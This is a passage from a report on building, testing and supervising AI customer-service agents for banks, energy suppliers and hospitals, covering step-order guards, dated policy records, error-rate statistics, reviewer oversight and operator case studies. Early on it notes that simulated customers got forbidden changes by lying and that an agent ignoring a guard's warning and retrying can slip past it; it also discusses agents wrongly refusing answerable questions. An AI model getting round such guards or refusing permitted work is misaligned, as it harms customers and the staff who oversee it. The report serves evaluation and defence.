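PolicyGuide was most useful in telecom, where more than half of the requirements depend on the order of steps. To collect an overdue bill, for example, the agent must confirm that it is overdue, send a payment request, wait for the customer to accept, take the payment, and check that the bill shows as paid before telling the customer so. Neither PolicyGuide's gain in retail nor its lead over PolicyGuard on airline tasks was statistically significant.

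An agent can reach the right result through the wrong steps. Kang and colleagues checked both the result and the order of steps in 160 telecom runs. The agent got both right in 56.2% of runs with PolicyGuide, 17.5% with no guard and 13.1% with PolicyGuard. This measure is more relevant than the result alone for a bank that must verify a customer's identity before discussing an account.

Giving the agent the map in its instructions worked much less well than the full system. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, pass^4 was 25.0% with no guard, 32.5% with the map in the instructions and 67.5% with the full system. On retail tasks, adding the map to the instructions lowered the score from 57.5% to 35.0%. So a firm that pastes a flowchart into its prompt is unlikely to get the same benefit.

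PolicyGuide also reduced how often simulated customers got forbidden changes by lying, from 20.0% of attempts with no guard to 8.7%. But it blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that ignores the warning and tries again at once can succeed. If the verifier fails, the agent carries on without it. A bank should therefore put absolute limits, such as the maximum refund, in the software that carries out the action.

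The verifier added between $0.34 and $0.56 to the cost of each task and made conversations about five and a half times as long. A telecom conversation took about four minutes of computing instead of 45 seconds. The extra cost and time may be justified for a disputed payment but not for a question about opening hours.

### Keeping the knowledge base current

Every design except free generation depends on somebody keeping the firm's rules up to date. The most useful thing to record is when each rule starts and stops applying, which a publication date doesn't show. Ahmed and colleagues gave models outdated guidance and asked each question twice, dated once before the guidance changed and once after. Given only these dates, the models rarely adjusted their answers. When the text also included the date the guidance stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 70B did so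 in 47 cases when that date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

Removing expired passages before the model receives them is safer still. In the Night Saver example, a filter on the end date would have removed the 9p page before the keyword count. Ranking newer documents higher is a weaker safeguard. It reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and wrong dates could make it rank the outdated document higher.

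The filter has to use the date the question is about. A customer who asks in December about a charge from August needs August's rate. The medical-billing checker uses ordinary software to choose the version of the billing rules that applied on the relevant date. Withdrawn versions should therefore stay out of answers about the present but remain in an archive that the software can search by date.

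When a firm withdraws a policy, the withdrawal also has to apply to every copy. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), which concerns agents that store information between conversations, points out that a withdrawn policy passes any check on where it came from, because the firm did write it. The paper proposes checking whether a record is still valid each time the agent reads it. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, reports that ordinary retrieval gave the replaced value 15% to 40% of the time, and that retiring the old value whenever a new one contradicts it reduced this to nearly zero. Yadav develops the product that applies this rule. The rule suits single values such as a unit rate, but a person needs to decide whether a new paragraph replaces an old exception.

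Changes can be small and easy to miss. The documents in *TimelyRAG* (2026), a test of retrieval on changing policies, share most of their text between versions and differ in a clause, such as a refund period cut from 30 days to 14. A record for each rule makes the change visible. For the wait before a household can go to the Energy Ombudsman, a supplier's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
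|---|---|
| Rule | The household can go to the Energy Ombudsman after eight weeks |
| Applies until | No date yet; the government has announced a cut to six weeks |
| Region and customers | Great Britain; households |
| Source | The regulations on complaint handling |
| Owner | Head of complaints |
| Next check | Weekly until the cut takes effect |

The region tag stops the agent from giving one country's rule to a customer in another, as long as the software takes the region from the account. Giving each rule one named owner prevents two departments from updating different copies. The owner should also be responsible for the approved replies, engine code and training examples that use the rule, because changing only the web page would leave the old version in all of them.

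### Which design for which question

The choices below are a judgement from the evidence above, and a firm should adjust them to the cost of its own errors.

| Type of question | Where the answer comes from | Main check before sending | Hand over when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rights and deadlines, such as how to complain | Approved reply | The passage is in force for this customer's region | No approved passage fits |
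| Prices, balances and amounts owed | Tariff database or calculator; the model words the result | Every figure matches the right field and date | The record is missing or the customer disputes it |
| Eligibility, insurance cover and back bills | Rules engine, with the model asking for missing facts | The reply states the decision and its conditions | A fact remains unknown or needs judgement |
| General explanations, such as how a smart meter works | Retrieval with citations | Each claim has support in a current passage | The search finds no adequate source |
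| Questions that combine several policies | Retrieval with citations, using a strong model | Support for each claim, plus a list of required conditions | The policies conflict |
| Changes to an account, such as a payment or a replacement card | The firm's own systems, with a guard on the order of steps | The tool record confirms each step | The agent is blocked twice at the same step |
| Disputed payments | A fixed procedure that opens a case | The case number exists | The customer reports continuing fraud |
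| Symptoms mentioned in a healthcare chat | Approved safety message | The message matches the urgency of the symptom | Always, and at once |
| Greetings and requests to clarify | Free generation | The reply contains no figures, rules or promises | The customer asks for a person |

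## Testing the system before customers use it

A firm that has chosen how its agent will produce answers still has to find out how often they are wrong. It needs to test the complete agent, because a model that does well on a public leaderboard can still fail once a firm adds its own data and safeguards, as Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, guidance from the country's AI safety institute, points out. The work has eight steps:

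1. List the rules the agent may talk about.
2. Write cases for each exception, region and date that changes the answer.
3. Add questions that the documents do not answer.
4. Add customers who assert something false.
5. Have people who know the sector agree on the reference answers.
6. Run each case several times.
7. Grade how serious each error is, as well as whether the answer is correct.
8. Set the threshold for release before the first scored run.

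### From a rule to test cases

The list of rules can come from the knowledge base, if the firm keeps a record for each rule. The list should also name the subjects the agent must refuse. One bank put both into its chatbot's instructions, along with a full map of its services and the precise conditions that made a question out of scope, according to *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), a report by Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA).

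One rule can produce many test cases. For example, the back-billing rule stops British suppliers charging for energy used more than 12 months before they billed for it. Suppose a household asks about a bill dated 1 December 2026 that covers 20 months at £62.50 a month. The bill totals £1,250, but the household owes only £750, for the most recent 12 months. Each case below changes one detail of this enquiry.

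| Case | What changes | Reference answer | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier bill | The supplier correctly billed April to November 2025 in January 2026, and the household never paid | £1,250 | Answering £750 without checking earlier bills |
| 2. Possible obstruction | A note on the account says that a meter reader "could not get in" | At least £750; staff must decide about the other £500 | Telling the household that it owes £1,250 |
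| 3. Region | The home is in Belfast | The supplier's guidance for Northern Ireland, or a handover if it has none | Applying the rule for Great Britain |
| 4. Date | The bill is dated 1 August 2026 and covers December 2024 to July 2026; the customer asks in December | £750, for August 2025 to July 2026 | Counting back from the question, which gives £500 |
| 5. No answer in the documents | The customer asks to spread the £750 over 30 months, and no document sets a maximum | The agent cannot confirm this and hands over | Agreeing to the plan |
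| 6. False assertion | The customer writes that Ofgem has cut the limit to six months | £750, because the limit is still 12 months | Accepting £375 |

Every test case also needs an expiry date. Ofgem plans to change its billing rules from the start of 2027, and a test that still uses an old reference answer would then mark a correct reply as wrong.

A language model can draft test questions in bulk. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how Verify AI, a testing firm, used one to generate questions from the document a road-safety chatbot relies on. But questions written from a document tend to use its vocabulary and to be answered in it, which makes them easier than the questions customers send. Past customer emails and call transcripts are a better source of wording.

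An agent that refused everything would pass case 5, so the test also has to count wrongful refusals. Changi Airport's testers measured the share of refused requests that were within the chatbot's remit and covered by its documents. One Hong Kong bank let a model answer "not sure" when deciding whether a piece of information referred to a particular customer, but HKMA reports that many of the "not sure" answers were wrong because the training data had too few ambiguous examples. The bank added an uncertainty threshold that sent doubtful cases to compliance staff, and used their decisions to improve the model.

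### Agreeing on the right answers

Two experts should write each reference answer separately and then compare the two versions. If two billing specialists can't agree whether "could not get in" proves obstruction, for example, the agent shouldn't decide it either, and the reference answer should be to hand the case to a person.

The experts also need to say which facts a summary must get right. A standard score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, but in an example from AI Verify Foundation, a wrong number of polyps can make the whole summary of a colonoscopy report useless. Such guidance is hard to write. Changi General Hospital in Singapore, which tested a tool for summarising medical reports, had difficulty getting specialists to write a scoring guide that covered every scenario, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025).

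Even a common measure such as "faithfulness" has two meanings. It can require that the documents support each claim, or only that they don't contradict it. If an agent promises a refund within five days and the documents don't mention timing, the reply passes only under the second meaning.

Testing before release takes most of the effort. AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) reports that 13 people from the Singaporean bank UOB and the consultancy PwC spent about 600 hours in total testing a chatbot for bank staff with questions about ten public documents. The cost of running the models was negligible. The bank's real questions and checked answers were confidential, so PwC had to write new ones for the bank to review. Other tests in the same programme often took 50 to 100 hours.

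### Repeating and rewording each case

A single correct reply may be luck. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose measuring consistency separately from accuracy. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs the agent passes, and then average the results over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent passes every time or fails every time, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

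The researchers applied this and 11 other measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models handled customer service for a simulated airline, from a test called τ-bench, and general assistant tasks such as web research. Outcomes varied between runs even though the researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero wherever the model allowed it. One Hong Kong bank used a temperature of 0.1 to 0.3 to reduce invented answers. A low temperature is sensible, but a bank that uses one still has to repeat its tests.

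Princeton's results page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists scores for 13 agents on 50 airline tasks. Their consistency across repeated runs ranged from 0.38 to 0.72. With five runs per task, an agent scoring 0.38 must have passed some runs and failed others on at least 33 of the 50 tasks. The most consistent agent was also the least accurate, at 21.3%, because it mostly failed the same tasks each time, so a firm needs figures for both accuracy and consistency.

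Rewording a request can also change how accurately a model handles it. Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of each instruction, much as one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". They divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording and capped the result at 1. Scores on the Princeton page range from 0.77 to 1.00. If an electricity agent with a score of 0.77 got 90% of questions right in the test team's wording, it would get about 69% right when customers worded them differently.

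Most models performed well even when the researchers made 20% of tool calls fail. An operator should still include a few test cases where the account lookup times out, because an agent that takes a failed lookup to mean there is no earlier bill would get case 1 wrong.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general tasks. Newer models may do better, but a firm that upgrades its model for higher accuracy shouldn't assume its answers will also become more consistent.

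When a case fails, the team needs to know which component caused the failure. At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm Softserve compared the facts the model had extracted with the correct ones, then checked which recommendation those facts implied under the medical guideline. For a back bill, the team can similarly record the passage retrieved, the bills found and the amount calculated, as well as the final reply.

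### Grading severity and fixing the threshold

Testers can rate errors as serious, moderate or minor. A serious error could make customers lose money or a right, or harm their health. A moderate error leads to a wasted call or a later correction, and a minor error has none of these effects. In case 2, telling the household that it owes £1,250 is serious, because the household may pay £500 that it doesn't owe. If the agent in case 4 says £500 and the supplier later asks for the other £250, the error is probably moderate, unless the household has already spent the money.

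An average score can hide serious errors. The testing firm AIDX graded replies from HealthHub, a public health-information assistant in Singapore, from 5 for a safe refusal down to 1 for full compliance with a harmful request. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) warns that a score of 4.9 could still conceal critical risks. For example, if 39 replies score 5 and one scores 1, the simple average is 4.9. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time may do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

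The release threshold should therefore have several parts. A supplier might require:

- no serious error in a random sample of 3,000 enquiries;
- the right answer in all five runs of each back-billing case;
- wrongful refusals in fewer than 5% of the questions the documents answer.

The firm should write down its pass criteria and its definition of a serious error before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a team under pressure to launch can reclassify a serious error as moderate or decide that the test case was unfair. The criteria also depend on whether staff or customers read the answer first. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to staff but unacceptable working alone.

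Developers also need to set aside some test cases that they don't see while building the system. The Hong Kong banks typically reserved about 10% of their data for a final test and used the rest to train and adjust their models. If a team fixes its agent after a failed test and then reruns the same cases, passing shows only that the agent now handles those cases.

### How many cases a low error rate requires

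Suppose the agent makes no serious error in 300 independent cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

At a million conversations a year, a 1% rate of serious errors means 10,000 of them. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 300 clean cases can't rule out 10,000. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the firm needs n clean cases such that 0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives the approximate bound.

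| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound | Serious errors this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 100 |

At five minutes per reply, experts need 250 hours to grade 3,000 cases. That sample supports an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of serious errors only if the test finds none. If it finds one, the same bound requires about 4,750 cases. The firm should choose between the two sample sizes before testing rather than extend the test after an error appears.

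A good agent can also fail such a test. If its true rate of serious errors is 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without one. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. So a firm that wants to demonstrate a rate below 0.1% needs an agent with a much lower rate, or a larger sample that allows a few errors.

Testing 10,000 prompts gives about a 63% chance of revealing a failure that occurs on 0.01% of prompts, and raising that chance to 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. Published advice can greatly understate the number needed. In a guest column in the *Assurance Pilot Main Report*, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch such a failure with 99.99% confidence.

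### When the bound does not hold

The calculation is valid only if the firm drew its cases at random from the enquiries customers will send. Suppose 80% of enquiries are simple and the agent makes a serious error in 0.1% of them, while the other 20% involve an exception and the agent makes a serious error in 10% of them. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.08%, or 20,800 serious errors in a million conversations. If all 300 test questions are simple, the agent has a 74% chance of making no serious errors in the test. The firm would then wrongly conclude that the overall rate is at most about 1%.

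Cases like the six above distort the estimate the other way, because they contain far more exceptions than ordinary enquiries do. A firm therefore needs both handwritten cases to find faults and a random sample of real enquiries to estimate the error rate. Before launch, the sample has to come from messages customers sent to staff, and people may write differently to a chatbot. If the firm knows what share of enquiries involves each rule, it can test the enquiries for each rule separately and weight the results by those shares.

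The cases must also be independent. Running 60 cases five times produces 300 replies, but if the five replies to a case tend to pass or fail together, the firm has little more evidence than if it had run each case once. The bound from 60 cases with no failures is about 4.9%.

Graders also miss errors. If a model judge detects only 80% of serious errors, 300 clean results support an upper bound of about 1.24% on the serious error rate. If the judge never detects when an answer omits an exception, clean results support no bound on that kind of error. AI Verify Foundation reports that most testers in its programme used model judges, and recommends having people check and calibrate them. PwC saw no sign in its own tests that judges favoured agents built on related models.

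### Faults in the test itself

A reference answer can be wrong too. On τ-bench, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Rabanser and colleagues, who credit Cuadron and colleagues (2025) with finding these problems, based their results on the other 26 tasks. Accuracy was significantly higher on those 26. The agents also seemed better at judging their own success, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that confidently solves a task look overconfident.

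Flawed tasks can raise an agent's score as well as lower it. The most accurate agent scored 58.8% on the original 50 tasks. Only 26 of those tasks (52%) were sound, so the agent must have passed some of the flawed ones.

An operator's own test set may contain just as many errors. Teams naturally check the reference answer when the agent fails, but if they check only failures, their corrections can raise the score and never lower it. An expert should also recheck a random sample of the passes.

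Some automatic measures don't test whether an answer is correct. A Hong Kong bank trained a model to write reports on suspected money laundering and scored it with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a text's wording matches a reference. Both scores rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86, which is good evidence that the model had learned the house style but would be poor evidence that answers to customers were accurate. If the correct answer is "You owe £750 for the past 12 months", the answer "You owe £1,250 for the past 12 months" matches seven of its eight words, an overlap of 0.875, but gets the amount wrong by £500.

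### Outside testers and regulators' schemes

An outside firm can run the tests or check them. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testers. Singapore's digital regulator and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, ran the pilot. Neither asked for access to the test results, so the pilot's case studies describe the methods in detail but seldom the outcomes.

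| System | Tester | What the tester examined | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthHub assistant, from the national health-technology agency Synapxe | AIDX | About 500 standard cases and 700 generated attacks, mainly for unsafe or abusive content | No scores |
| Assure.ai, a customer-service chatbot from Fourtitude | AIDX | 68 sensitive prompts and 680 attacks based on them, on race, religion, culture and general safety | A disguised chart only |
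| UOB's chatbot for bank staff | PwC | Accuracy, completeness and consistency | No scores |

Fourtitude works with banks and utilities, and its chatbot is meant to handle matters such as bill enquiries. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) states that the company named accuracy as a priority but that the pilot did not test it. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025) reports that a later test with the firm Dynamo AI did cover invented answers. For HealthHub, 17 scenarios specifically checked whether the assistant kept to its knowledge base, five about healthy habits and 12 about alcohol. PwC could test only a copy of UOB's chatbot, without the bank's exact prompts, so its results are a proxy for the live tool.

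A buyer should therefore not treat participation in the pilot as proof of accuracy. It should ask the vendor for the tester's report and ask how many cases the tester used, how the tester chose them and which version of the agent the tester examined. Computing costs need not prevent testing. AIDX's cloud bill for HealthHub was about $221, although the whole exercise took four weeks. Suitable test data were harder to get, and 13 of the 17 organisations had trouble finding or generating them. The pilot became a continuing programme in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), and now has further case studies in healthcare, finance and customer service.

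In Hong Kong's generative AI sandbox, banks test their own systems with computing power, technical help and feedback from supervisors. The first group had 15 projects from ten banks, including HSBC, Standard Chartered, Citibank and Hang Seng Bank. For chatbots, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) suggests measuring response time, the share of answers that agree with the knowledge base, and the share that contain invented or unverifiable information. Its summary of outcomes mostly covers savings and satisfaction. Preparing reports on suspicious transactions took 30% to 80% less time, and users rated 86% of outputs favourably, though these ratings don't measure accuracy. HKMA also links to fact sheets from individual banks.

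HSBC (2025) said its sandbox trials confirmed that a chatbot could feasibly handle customer interactions without passing them to staff. The announcement gives no error rate, and a chatbot that never passes a case to staff may be guessing in cases such as the disputed meter access. The South China Morning Post reported that the second group of banks has 27 projects, many of which aim to improve accuracy and consistency.

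The FCA's AI Live Testing gives firms that are ready to use AI in live markets regulatory support and help from the testing company Advai. The first group joined in October 2025, according to Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit. Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications* lists the eight firms in the second group: Aereve, Coadjute, Barclays, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (through Scottish Widows), UBS and Palindrome. Jones (2026) reported in *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* that their projects include support for investment decisions, explanations of credit scores, and identity and money-laundering checks.

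The FCA promised to publish a report on good and poor practice later in 2026. Its evaluation of the scheme is due in the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, *FS25/5*, 2025). A bank that launches an agent before then cannot compare its error threshold with the evaluation's findings.

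## Supervising the live service and correcting its errors

Tests before release show how an agent performs with the enquiries, documents and model available at the time. After launch, tariffs change, vendors update their models and customers ask things nobody tested, so the operator has to keep checking real answers. Staff can approve every reply before it goes out, take over when a conversation meets preset conditions, or review a sample of finished conversations.

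### What each form of oversight costs and catches

Staff can stop any error before it reaches the customer only if they approve every reply. This works better for email than for live chat, where the customer would have to wait for both the model and the reviewer. If staff step in only when set triggers occur, an error in any other conversation reaches the customer. Reviewing a sample of finished conversations comes too late to help those customers, but it measures how often the agent is wrong when it works alone.

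Suppose a supplier receives 8,000 routine emails a week. Staff need two minutes to write a reply, one minute to check a draft and five minutes to review a finished conversation against the customer's records.

| What staff do | Staff time per week | What happens when the agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write every reply | 267 hours | Not applicable, though staff make errors of their own |
| Approve every draft | 133 hours | A careful reviewer can correct the draft |
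| Take over the 10% of emails that meet a trigger | 27 hours, or more if these cases are harder | Staff prevent the error only if the email met a trigger |
| Review 400 random conversations afterwards | 33 hours | The customer has already received the answer, but the firm may find and correct it |

Triggers and sampling together take about 60 hours, less than half the time needed to approve every draft. A service can sensibly switch to them one subject at a time. Staff approve every draft on a new subject and count how often they correct its substance. Once corrections are rare, the agent answers alone on that subject, and staff resume approving drafts if the sampled error rate rises. Staff should keep approving clinical advice for now, because there are few safety results for agents that answer patients alone.

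### How well reviewers catch fluent errors

There is little evidence on what share of fluently worded errors reviewers notice. In the Dutch hospital trial of drafted replies, the clinician who corrected the advice about a stool sample knew what the laboratory would test it for. A reviewer who saw only the draft would probably have sent it. Reviewers therefore need the customer's record and the source passages next to the draft.

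The FCA ran two pilot projects on language models in consumer finance and concluded, among other things, that checking the models' output takes both human judgement and automated tools, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025). An email that Octopus Energy, a British electricity supplier, published as an example of its agent's work suggests how to divide the checking. It gives the customer's tariff, two unit rates, two standing charges, an end date and the exit fee. Software can compare all of these with the account instantly, however many emails there are. A person is more likely to notice that a customer who asks about a tariff a week before it ends also needs to know what happens afterwards.

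A firm can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by slipping drafts with known errors into their queue. If they stop 35 of 50, they catch about 70%, although with so few drafts the true figure could be anywhere from 56% to 81%. At a 70% catch rate, if 2% of real drafts are wrong, about 0.6% of replies would still reach customers with an error, or 48 of the 8,000 emails each week. Some planted drafts should leave out an exception, since a reviewer who spots every wrong price may still overlook an omission. The software must also block planted drafts from being sent, even if a reviewer approves them.

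### When the agent should hand over

According to Ulster Bank's *How do I use 24/7 Messaging?*, the bank's digital assistant, Cora, transfers customers to staff when it can't answer. Every service needs this rule, but it is a weak safeguard when the service is built on a language model, because models seldom decline to answer. Separate software should therefore check each customer message and draft reply for conditions that call for a member of staff.

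| Trigger | Example | What staff need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed charge | "That card payment wasn't me" | Confirm that a case exists and when the bank must finish investigating |
| Sign of vulnerability | "I've been struggling with letters since the stroke" | Ask what help the customer needs and record it |
| Complaint | "This is the third time I've told you" | Log a complaint, even if the customer hasn't used the word |
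| Disconnection | "The meter runs out tonight and I can't top it up" | Deal with it the same day |
| Symptoms | "My calf has swollen up and it hurts to breathe" | Follow up after the agent has sent the approved safety message |
| Low support in the documents | No current passage supports the draft | Answer the customer and tell the owner of the knowledge base what is missing |

Vulnerability is probably the hardest to detect, because customers often mention it in passing or not at all. The FCA has praised a firm's use of AI to check call recordings for signs of it, according to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*. Similar software could check chats while the customer is still there, which is more useful than checking afterwards. Linklaters also warns that AI can have biases that harm particular groups of customers, so firms using such software should check which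 customers' difficulties it misses.

Providers can't rely only on customers asking to speak to a person. Ofgem's *Understanding AI in the energy sector* points out that some people can't use digital systems or don't realise they are dealing with AI. Customers who believe a wrong answer also have no reason to ask.

Staff who take over a conversation need the customer's own words. NatWest's version of Cora summarises conversations for staff, according to IBM's *AI-led answers, empathy-led service*. A summary saves time, but it may leave out the sentence that triggered the handover or repeat the AI agent's mistake as fact.

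### What operators have done

**Octopus Energy** started by using AI to draft customer emails. TheWrap's *AI Satisfies Customers Better than Human Customer Support, CEO Says* reported an early account from its chief executive, Greg Jackson, who said that AI was doing the work of 250 people and that its output scored 80% for customer satisfaction, against 65% for trained staff. techUK (2024) later described Magic Ink, a drafting tool from Kraken, then Octopus's technology arm. Staff used it for about 35% of customer emails, which scored around 70%. Kraken's *Powering exceptional customer service* now reports that AI writes the first draft of 60% of service emails.

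In 2026 the company went further with Arlo, an agent that replies to customers itself. Octopus Energy (2026) reported that during a three-month trial Arlo handled about 8,000 emails a week, or 4% of those the company received in the UK. Arlo answers routine questions about tariff renewals, payment dates and account details. Vulnerable customers, sensitive cases and complex complaints always go to staff. Every email Arlo sends is labelled as coming from Arlo, and customers can reach a person by replying to it.

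Octopus Energy's AI assistant, Arlo, scored 76% for satisfaction, compared with 72% for similar replies from staff. The company began a wider roll-out in August. Its *How Arlo, our AI assistant, is helping our humans help you* says that staff monitor Arlo's messages for accuracy, and admits that Arlo "won't be 100% perfect from the start".

Neither announcement gives an error rate, and a customer who asks what tariff they are on usually can't tell whether the 21.23p in the reply is correct. Speed may also have helped Arlo's score, since it sent the reply published as an example within a minute. The choice of subjects is more reassuring than the score, because software can check most of these answers against the customer's account.

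**NatWest** has used the chatbot Cora since 2017. Cora used to direct customers to a page on their subject, but in 2024 the bank introduced Cora+, which uses retrieval to answer in the chat. The bank planned Cora+ as a 12-week experiment and then kept it running. By the end of 2025, customer journeys using generative AI had grown from four to 21, according to NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology*. The bank also planned to offer 25,000 customers an assistant, built on OpenAI's models, that answers questions about their recent spending. NatWest Group's *Succeeding with customers through tech, data and AI* describes this feature as a test with selected customers. It also counts 12.9 million retail conversations with Cora in 2025, including those that did not use generative AI.

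IBM, which helped build NatWest's Cora+, quotes a NatWest director as reporting "up to 150% improvement in satisfaction with some of the questions". NatWest Group's *NatWest & OpenAI collaborate to accelerate cutting-edge AI transformation* reports a 150% improvement in customer satisfaction, without "up to" or "some". If satisfaction means the percentage of customers who were happy, it can rise by 150% only from 40% or less, because 2.5 times 40% is 100%. The figure therefore suggests that Cora+ replaced some very unpopular answers, but it doesn't show how many of the new answers were correct.

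NatWest's *What is Cora?* tells customers that the bank stores their conversations for monitoring, but not how many of those conversations staff read or what they find. According to Angeloni's *FCA reveals first group of financial firms*, NatWest also joined the first group in the FCA's live-testing scheme, which covers the monitoring of live systems. Other banks can draw on the FCA's *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026, which collects examples of good and poor practice from that scheme and from the regulator's supervision of firms.

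In July 2025, **Commonwealth Bank of Australia** put 45 customer-service roles under review after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. Three weeks later it decided to keep the roles, Crozier (2025) reported in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The bank apologised to the staff and acknowledged that it "should have been more thorough", according to the Cootamundra Herald's *Commonwealth Bank reverses AI chatbot job cuts, admits error*.

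The bank said the bot had cut calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, as TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn* reports. TechRadar concluded that the bot couldn't do the staff's work, but the bank's admission was about how many staff it needed, and neither side published a rate of wrong answers. Companies planning handovers should keep enough staff until they are certain that calls have fallen, because a handover trigger doesn't protect a worried customer if nobody answers the phone.

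The Dutch hospital supervised its model most strictly of the four operators, since a clinician read every draft before sending a reply. It published how much of the drafts clinicians used, but not how many errors they missed. So none of the four provides an error rate that another firm could use as a benchmark, and each firm has to measure its own.

### Estimating the live error rate

Suppose reviewers check 400 randomly chosen conversations and find eight with an error, which is 2%. Another random sample would give a somewhat different figure, so the firm also needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small percentages:

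(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.02 and n = 400, the 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) is about 1.0% to 3.9%. In a million conversations a year, that is 10,000 to 39,000 errors.

A sample of this size can't detect small changes from week to week. Even if the true rate stays at 2%, about one weekly sample in nine will contain 12 or more errors. A manager who sees the count rise from 8 to 12 should check another batch before blaming the latest model update.

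#### Correcting for a model judge

A model judge can read every conversation, but it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of sound answers. With a true error rate of 2%, 10,000 conversations would divide as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound answers | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 454 | 9,546 | 10,000 |

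Only 160 of the 454 flags are right, or about 35%. Sound answers are so much more common that 3% of them outnumber 80% of the errors. If the firm reported the share of flagged conversations, 4.54%, as its error rate, it would more than double the true figure. It can correct the estimate if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

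= (0.0454 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.02

When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends heavily on how often the judge flags sound answers. The same 454 flags imply an error rate of 3.3% if the judge flags 2% of sound answers, but 0.7% if it flags 4%. The 400 conversations that people checked are too few to estimate this false-flag rate precisely. If the judge flagged 12 of the 392 sound ones, the rate could be anywhere from about 1.8% to 5.3%.

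A better method is to have people check all the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest. Suppose they confirm 160 errors among the 454 flags, then find four in 1,000 unflagged conversations. That 0.4% rate suggests about 38 errors among all 9,546 unflagged conversations. The estimated total is about 198 errors, or 2.0% of all conversations, with an interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.6%. This estimate doesn't depend on any assumption about the judge. The unflagged sample also shows what the judge misses, such as omitted exceptions.

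The same staff could instead have checked 1,454 conversations at random. They would have found about 29 errors to correct rather than 164, and the interval would have been wider, at about 1.4% to 2.8%. Both estimates include only the errors that reviewers notice. If reviewers notice 80% of errors, a measured rate of 2% means a true rate of about 2.5%.

Random samples are poor at finding rare faults. If an outdated page causes an error in one conversation in 1,000, a weekly sample of 400 has only a 33% chance of including such an error, so the fault would typically go unseen for weeks. Targeted searches for problems such as prices that don't match the tariff database, or promises with no matching tool record, can find it sooner. Staff who correct the same answer twice should also have a simple way to report it.

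### What to do when an answer was wrong

Suppose that on 4 December a reviewer at the supplier with the outdated Night Saver page finds that the agent has quoted 9p per kilowatt-hour, although the rate has been 11p since 1 October. The supplier should then take six steps.

1. **Preserve the record.** Before anyone edits the page, staff save the conversation, the passages retrieved, the account data, the agent's instructions and the model version. Without these, nobody can establish whether the search or the model caused the error, or show an ombudsman what the customer was told.

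2. **Stop the answer.** Questions about Night Saver prices go to staff, or get an approved reply with the current rate, until the repair passes its tests. Staff also correct any approved reply or example in the agent's instructions that repeats the old rate.

3. **Find every customer who received it.** The supplier searches its logs for every conversation since 1 October in which the model received the expired page. A search for "9p" would miss an answer that gave only the cost of a charge, £3.60. If call-centre staff used the same page, their customers need checking too.

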